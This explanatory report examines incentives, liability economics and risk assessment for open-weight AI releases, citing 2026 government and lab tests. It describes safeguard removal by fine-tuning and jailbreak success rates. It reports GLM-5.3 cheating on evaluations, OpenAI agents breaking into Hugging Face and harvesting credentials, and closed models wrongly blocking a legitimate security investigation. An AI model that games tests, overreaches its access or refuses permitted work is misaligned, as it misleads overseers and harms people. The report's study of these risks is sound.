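# Incentives and Institutions for Limiting Harm from Open-Weight and Misaligned AI Releases

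## What an open-weight release is and who can act after it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and decides whether to publish it, may keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Closed models remain the most capable, but open-weight models trail them by months. Open-weight models are popular because they cost little, adapt easily to special purposes and can run on users' own machines.

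Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. If someone does harm with them, or the model itself behaves badly, much of the damage may fall on people who had no part in the decision to publish. Governments, scholars and AI companies have proposed many ways to make developers and others take that damage into account, including liability and insurance, duties on the platforms that store and run models, testing before release, rewards for safer designs, and agreements between rivals. How well any of these could work depends on who can still act after release.

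### Weights, further training and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that combines them with the user's text to produce a reply. To set these weights during training, a computer runs the model on example text, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

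Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a general model the hospital's own terminology. Developers usually add safeguards in a similar way, with a late round of training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Those safeguards are stored in the weights, so further fine-tuning can erase them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this.

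Many people call all such models open source. Strictly, an open-source model must come with the code, the legal rights and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild it. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, counted 16 notable open releases. According to Tom's Hardware, none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Alibaba's licence limits commercial use of the largest version of its Qwen 3.8-Max, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports, but the model is still open-weight because anyone can obtain the file and change it.

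Some arrangements fall between a closed service and a public download. A developer can admit only vetted testers, or let approved researchers download the weights while everyone else uses a hosted version. A staged release moves through such steps in order, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 did in 2026. Chosen security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through a hosted service, and finally it released the full weights. The staging gave outsiders time to examine the model, but it may not have made the safeguards hard to defeat. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, the American company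 that makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the paper's view of the model's abilities but does not establish how weak its safeguards are.

### What the developer gives up

A closed developer controls access to its model and can monitor how people use it. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open-weight developer can do none of this once a copy runs on somebody else's computer, because it doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. It also can't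 count on hidden labels to identify AI-generated text and images. A closed service can add these labels to its output, but someone running a private copy can leave them out.

Open-weight models are also harder to fix. On a closed service, a correction reaches every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that it helps only where people choose to install it, and many products may be built on a single flawed model. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already released. Supporters and critics of open release agree on this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and Anthropic, which declined to sign the letter, makes the same point.

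A developer's control over a closed model is also incomplete. Customers who fine-tune the model through the developer's service can sometimes override its safeguards, and the developer sees their requests but little of what they do with the answers. If a thief publishes the model's weights, the developer loses control as completely as if it had released them itself.

An open-weight release also gives users control that the developer loses. They can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and no supplier can alter or withdraw their copy of the model. This control helped Hugging Face, the best-known library of downloadable models, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into its servers. Its staff first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News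 reports. The staff then used open-weight models instead.

A developer's choices before publication still affect the model after release. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model lacks that material at least until someone supplies it again, which a user can do in a prompt. Tse and colleagues count such filtering among the most durable defences available.

### Misuse, misalignment and accidental damage

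Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an experiment from October 2026. In it, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who did the same and used the attacks on people's computers would be misusing the model.

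A misaligned model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, without any user asking it to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports a mild example, in which the model cheated during evaluations by the security company Irregular, which also recorded violations of instructions. Cheating on a test does little harm beyond producing a misleading score, but the same tendency could do damage in a program that manages a firm's servers or payments.

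Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is reasonable as a claim about how often a model misbehaves, since publishing a model's weights does not change them. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because a closed developer that discovers the misbehaviour can withdraw the model the same day, whereas by the framework's own account there is no way to reach the copies of an open-weight model.

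People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model on ordinary customer-service transcripts, the new version may answer dangerous requests that the original declined, even though nothing in the transcripts is harmful. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2023 with harmless, commonly used training data, in work that Tse and colleagues cite. The bank may never notice if it tests the model only on banking questions.

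These routes can also combine in a single case. If the bank publishes its version and a fraudster uses it because it refuses fewer requests, the harm is misuse, but the well-meaning bank's carelessness made it easier.

### Who can still act

Once a released model is outside its developer's control, several parties can still act, but each can address only part of the problem.

| Party | Can still control | Cannot reach |
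|---|---|---|
| Developer | Licence terms, warnings, corrected versions, its own hosted service, the next release | Copies that others already hold |
| Modifier, who changes a released model | The content of the further training, tests of the result, whether to publish it | Copies of the modified version once it is public |
| Host that stores weights | Which files it lists and who may download them | Copies on other sites and private disks |
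| Host that runs models for customers | Whom it serves, what it monitors, when it cuts a customer off | Customers who move to another host or to their own hardware |
| Deployer, who builds the model into a product or process | Choice of version, filters, human checks, shutting the product down | Other firms' products built on the same weights |
| User | The requests and what becomes of the answers | Filters and limits in a deployer's product |

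One party may have several of these roles. A person who modifies a copy of the model and runs it at home is the modifier, deployer and user, and no one else is in a position to stop them.

The developer's licence gives less control than it appears to. @IT notes that lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers weights, and Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use often disappear when modifiers upload their own versions. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists the work that deployers take over from a closed supplier: infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance. A large bank may manage this, but a small shop that installs a free model and forgets about it probably will not.

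Modifying a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, takes skill and money, and few people have the computing power to retrain the largest ones. But one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then need only download it. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries in a search of Hugging Face for models with their refusals removed.

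Mozilla suggests running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who have the model's weights cannot run it without renting a cloud company's machines. Cloud companies therefore keep a good deal of practical control over the use of the very largest models. That control may not last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the best model of any size within a year or less.

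### Open models in late 2026

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Their main developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). @IT reports that the analyst firm RedMonk could name only a few exceptions among the largest and most capable models, such as Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron. Amazon released another, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish some open-weight models but keep their strongest ones closed.

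*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It defines a model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index of ability to when its own weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, stood at 177 days. The paper's figures for earlier releases show no steady narrowing, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

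Other methods give similar estimates. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models on cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two kinds of test behind the 4-to-7-month range. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. It trailed by about seven months in a simulated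 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the simulation less weight because it covers fewer scenarios.

In October, Barry used Epoch AI's own cyber index to estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6-7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two results use different measures, so they do not show that the gap has widened since July.

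All these figures compare public releases. Closed developers may reach a given level earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer. For anyone preparing defences, the lag is roughly the time between when a capability first appears in a model its developer controls and when it appears in open weights, which no one can recall.

In July 2026 the narrowness of that gap led to a political dispute. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of their price, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it had trained Kimi on Fable's answers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers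 of open models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides* reports that 179 startups protested on 22 July. Two days later Nvidia published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. They argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and help defenders, and that prohibiting them was the wrong way to deal with the risks. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports accusations that it was using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would miss the bad actors because few of them are legitimate American businesses. He asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests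 for all sufficiently capable models. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, since an attacker with a pathogen might move far faster than the people developing a vaccine. The New York Times nevertheless reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. By early August the administration had backed away from the curbs, at least for now, and turned to making American models more competitive.

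## Why a developer may release a model that harms others

A decision has an external cost when it harms people other than the decision-maker, and an external benefit when it helps them. Open-weight releases have both.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports of the case in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China. The banks and their customers bear the losses from such a break-in, and none of those losses appear in DeepSeek's accounts. Other harms to third parties are already routine. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*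 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Open releases also have real benefits. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses about as well as leading closed models on difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers do safety research on a model near the frontier. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek can charge the people who benefit in these ways.

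### Why companies give weights away

Large companies make most of the decisions about open AI, and they have business reasons to give away leading models even though training them is expensive. Nobel and colleagues think that the history of open-source software, with its volunteers and its ideal of sharing, misleads people about why companies do this.

Meta's Llama is the main example of how a developer can benefit from open release. Free weights attracted developers around the world, who built tools and applications for Llama at no cost to Meta and helped make its design a standard. Llama also put pressure on companies such as OpenAI that charge for access to their models. Meta had much less income from access fees to lose, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Open release also helped Meta recruit researchers, because they could be more public about their work there. Google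 had earlier done something similar with Android. Outside developers wrote apps that attracted customers, but Google did not make it easier to compete with Android itself.

A company can also profit by selling what people need to use a model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs chips to run it, either their own or rented from a cloud company. Nvidia therefore gains from a popular open-weight model no matter who trained it, and Alibaba can hope that businesses that adopt Qwen will run it on Alibaba's cloud. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the same plan in China's AI exports and compares it to Huawei's in telecoms. In this plan, the supplier gives away the weights and sells the products around them, and customers come to depend on the supplier.

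These reasons are weaker for a company that can charge for a model better than its competitors'. If Anthropic published the model it charges for, any cloud company could offer it for less. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal for more American releases by the Manhattan Institute think tank, says the leading American labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, championed open release in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

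### National strategy

Governments have their own reasons to encourage open models. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. A year earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan said open models had "geostrategic value", as Rogin and Frankel note in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

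For China, open release is also a way around American restrictions. Developers can share published weights abroad without an export licence, and countries with no leading developer of their own build on them. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes how wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption, and says this openness helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

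The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and calls open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. The committee is making a political case against Chinese technology. Losses alone don't prove a state plan, since young technology companies often sell below cost to win customers. The State Council's instruction is better evidence that the government wants the models to spread.

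### Adoption, licences and prices in 2026

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the Manhattan Institute. People had also built 151,448 other models on the site from Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta. Chinese models tend to have less restrictive licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which requires little more than credit to the original developer.

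Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a firm may download a model once and run it all year. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. Rogin and Frankel report that the share for all Chinese models, most of them open-weight, was close to 60% by August 2026. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so they may not be typical. However, its records leave out models that companies run on their own machines.

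Price explains much of this growth. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites the House investigation's figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use them through an online service. That is the largest gap, not a measure of the usual one, and the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run a model itself. Flexibility matters too. Uren notes that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Airbnb complained of the "limited flexibility" of closed models.

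Any company with enough servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Low prices are good for customers but limit what the developer earns. Some developers now want a larger share of the revenue, and the House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

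### Comparing the developer's gain with everyone's

A simple formula separates the developer's interest from everyone else's:

**V = B + S − H**

B is what the developer gains by publishing the weights instead of keeping them closed. S is the benefit to other people, and H is the expected added harm to them, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by how much the release raises its probability. V is the value of the release to society. A developer that cares only about its own interests publishes whenever B is above zero.

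Not all savings from lower prices count towards S. If a free model saves a bank $1m and costs a rival developer $1m in profit, the money has been transferred and S is unchanged. S grows when people use the model to do useful things they would not otherwise have done, or to do the same things with fewer resources.

Take an invented model for which B is $100m and S is $200m. It could help to cause a disaster costing $30bn. Another developer will publish an equivalent model in four months, so this release adds to the danger only until then. Suppose that during those months the release raises the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points. Four months is a third of a year, so the added chance is about 1 in 600:

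H = $30bn × 0.005 × 1/3 = $50m

V is then $100m + $200m − $50m, or +$250m, and the release is well worth making. If the added chance is instead 5 percentage points a year, H is $500m and V is −$200m, but the developer still gains $100m, so it publishes.

| Added yearly chance | H | V | Developer's gain if it pays for no harm | Developer's gain if it pays for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $50m | +$250m | +$100m | +$50m |
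| 2 points | $200m | +$100m | +$100m | −$100m |
| 5 points | $500m | −$200m | +$100m | −$400m |

Making the developer pay for the harm stops the release at 5 points, as it should. But it also stops the release at 2 points, which would have left society $100m better off. The developer would owe $200m for the harm and could collect nothing for the $200m of good the release did for other people. With these numbers, making the developer pay stops a release that would benefit society anywhere between 1 and 3 points.

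This gives supporters of open release a strong argument. If competition among hosts passes most of a model's value on to its users, S may often be several times B, and a rule that charges only for harm will then block many worthwhile releases. Even without such a rule, some valuable releases don't happen. A company that earns billions from a closed model has a negative B, so it keeps the weights private no matter how much good they might do elsewhere. Paying developers for some of the external benefit would help in both cases.

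Critics of open release can reply that the answer depends on H, which is very hard to estimate in advance. In the formula, a 1-in-60 chance of losing $30bn also counts the same as a certain loss of $500m. Many people would pay more than $500m to avoid that chance, and for them the release at 5 points is even worse than it appears in the table.

### Why safeguards attract little investment

A developer that ignores H also has little reason to reduce it. Suppose that, in the 5-point case, a safeguard costing $20m would halve the added chance. H would fall by $250m, and V would rise from −$200m to +$30m. But the developer's own gain would drop from $100m to $80m, so it would leave the safeguard out on financial grounds.

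Casper and colleagues describe private companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models as "currently limited". Research on better safeguards is a risky investment because further training can erase them. When outsiders attack the best methods for making a model resist tampering, the protection lasts only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which customers would notice. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break its safeguards. Casper and colleagues also call the science of managing these risks a collective good. If one company pays to discover a better method and publishes it, its rivals can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

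A survey covered what ten leading organisations had reported about safeguards for their most downloaded 2025 models. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, staged release or ways to trace copies. Only OpenAI had reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do to its model, gpt-oss. A developer may do safety work without describing it, and the survey stops in October 2025, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. The cost of safeguards does not fully explain why developers reported so few. One method of filtering dangerous material out of the training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

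Developers have some selfish reasons to be careful, such as fear of a public backlash. Customers will also pay for protection against dangers to themselves, but they have less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help someone else commit a crime. In a 2025 US government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The Manhattan Institute suggests that this weakness may be deliberate Chinese policy. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek earns little from refusals because they mostly protect people other than its customers. American developers have the same weak financial incentive and still did far better, so it can't be the whole explanation.

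### Developers with other motives

The formula works best for a company that wants profit and decides for itself whether to publish. A university lab earns little or no money from a release. Its benefits are citations and having other scientists check its results, so B is small and hard to express in dollars. Its researchers may also care about S for its own sake. They could still publish a harmful model if they believed it added half a percentage point of risk when the true figure was five points. Better information about H would help them more than the threat of a larger bill. Good intentions don't prevent misuse either. The volunteer research group EleutherAI released GPT-J as an open model, and others used it to build WormGPT, which criminals use to write malware and phishing emails.

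A state-backed firm may publish at a loss because its government values the influence. The government may also count only the effects on its own citizens. If a fifth of S and a fifth of H fall on them in the 5-point case, the government counts a gain of $40m ($100m + $40m − $100m), while the world loses $200m. A fine may not change the decision if the state covers it.

But a government also has more to fear than a company, because it has a whole population to protect. In his speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source but also warned about how AI was advancing. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

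The formula fits an anonymous leaker worst. An employee with a grudge, or a thief who thinks AI should belong to everyone, may gain nothing measurable in dollars, and no court can charge a person it cannot identify. The developer's incentives still matter, because the developer decides how well to guard the weights. If a leak would cost the developer $100m in lost sales and everyone else $500m, only the $100m gives the developer a financial reason to prevent it.

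## How much risk a release adds

In the formula above, H counts only harm that would not have happened without the release. A criminal who can already get the same help from a search engine or another free model gains little from the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added part marginal risk, defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

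### Comparing a release with what people can already do

The comparison starts with a specific threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The assessor then looks at how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters and criminal law limit it. The assessor can estimate what the open model adds only after these steps. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how easily people could build new defences, and they want the assessor to state every assumption.

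Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached very different answers. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had used Photoshop for years to make these images, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models still made the problem much worse because users could adapt them to a particular person, needed little skill once someone had shared the adapted version, and could run many of them on a phone or laptop. Large platforms can take the images down, but small or encrypted ones often don't.

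Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the team knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. The cheap Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 in October 2026 showed that this judgement no longer holds. It relied on an assumption the team had listed, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Such assumptions can fail as models improve, so an estimate of marginal risk needs to state when it was made.

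When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps, six were incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the dangers they studied, though the dangers may still be real. The method leaves out the benefits of a release, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small additions that accumulate

Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the best model already public. A rule that blocks any release adding a full point or more would allow all five, which together would add 2.5 points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Simultaneous releases are even harder to handle, because if two developers publish equally dangerous models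 on the same day, each can truthfully claim that its release adds nothing, since the other model would have been public anyway.

How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline used for comparison. A developer can compare its model with the technology of a fixed date, such as 2023, before modern AI systems were widespread, or with the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that each developer make its choice clear.

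Only the fixed baseline resolves the objection about accumulation. With it, the third developer in the example would have to report 1.5 points instead of 0.5, and the rule would block the release. But the fixed baseline overstates how much risk one developer can prevent by withholding a model. If four similar models are already public, withholding the fifth prevents at most half a point of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others continue with weaker safeguards, but that a moving standard allows "risk creep".

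Both numbers are worth reporting, because governments need the total and a developer needs to know how much its own decision would change it. The total can also fall. If hospitals, banks and software companies improve their defences quickly enough, people might be in no more danger than they were in 2023, even after a more capable model is released.

Developers should be careful about justifying a release by arguing that a rival has already released something just as bad. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company's chatbot with the same fault will harm that company's customers too. One company that lowers its standards may also lead many others to lower theirs at the same time.

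How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. The American developer Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. It rates a risk as "Limited" if its model does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam that rating for biological weapons. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and one point above Kimi K3. The lowest of the 13 scored 48.3%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist. Beam adds almost no risk compared with Kimi K3, but all 13 models may add a great deal compared with 2023, although a written test can't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

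### Testing the worst version of a model

Attackers can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a test of the released version may badly understate the danger. To account for this, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattack before the company released the models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

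Their altered version of gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that also did not refuse, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was also worse than o3 at cyberattacks. OpenAI judged o3 itself to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and this helped OpenAI decide to publish it.

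This is a much better test than counting refusals. It probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than rival open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same dangerous training. But OpenAI was also judging its own product. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this kind of decision relies on "a moving target" and has no external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without comparable evaluations. The test also covered only what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025, while anyone who keeps a copy can try again with whatever tools and training methods exist in 2028.

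### Safeguards that last longer

Developers who want longer-lasting protection can filter the training data. OpenAI cut the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seems to have achieved little.

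Filtering the training data much more thoroughly worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text about dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew little about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

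The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, so filtering may reduce the risk from a model that can browse the web by less than tests without web access suggest. Filtering looks like the most promising lasting safeguard, but it may work less well for Kimi K3, which is about 400 times as large as the models in this experiment. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from the science left in its training data.

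### Kimi K3 and GLM in government tests

The British and American government testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the planned release of the model's weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open model, and 28.5 for the best American closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also asked it to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In 41 tasks, it never built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models averaged 20.

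Kimi K3 added six steps to what open models could do but was still more than 11 steps behind the best closed ones. But the testers had switched off part of the closed models' protection to measure their full ability, which members of the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so many criminals may find it more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses to help. Real companies should be harder to break into than the simulated network, which had no defenders and where setting off an alarm had no consequences.

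CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why refusal tests can make a model seem safer than it is. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved building attacks and did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place and treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

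In Reflection AI's tests of scientific knowledge, the later GLM-5.3 scored 78.2% on questions relevant to chemical weapons, the highest of the 13 open models. Guessing would score 25%. On difficult research questions in biology, GLM-5.3 scored 37.5% and Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, while the average biologist with a PhD scored below 14%. But neither model refused more than 35.9% of high-risk biology requests.

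These tests measure only the models' written answers. Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people, in which 20 participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

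The trial is too weak to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One participant's score of 56 might easily be chance in a group of ten, but it is a reason to run a much bigger trial. A release can give a very large number of people access to a model, and for a pandemic the worry is what the most successful few could do.

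### Help for defenders

An open model was used for defence in a real attack during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) says the agents were being evaluated at the time. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models behind the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model.

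Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the investigation, in which staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. After the closed models blocked the work, the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

The benefits of a release also depend on what people could have done without it. If closed suppliers gave trusted security teams a less restricted version, an open model would add less. Hugging Face had no such arrangement ready when it needed one, and even with one, it would have had to send stolen credentials to another company. It concludes only that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and it says the case is not an argument against safeguards. This restraint makes its account more believable,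 because its business depends on open models.

The case is good evidence that open models can help people respond to cyberattacks. It is weaker evidence that they help defenders more than attackers overall, because GLM-5.2 also complied when CAISI's testers asked it to build attacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all, and that experts polled early on leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage in the short term.

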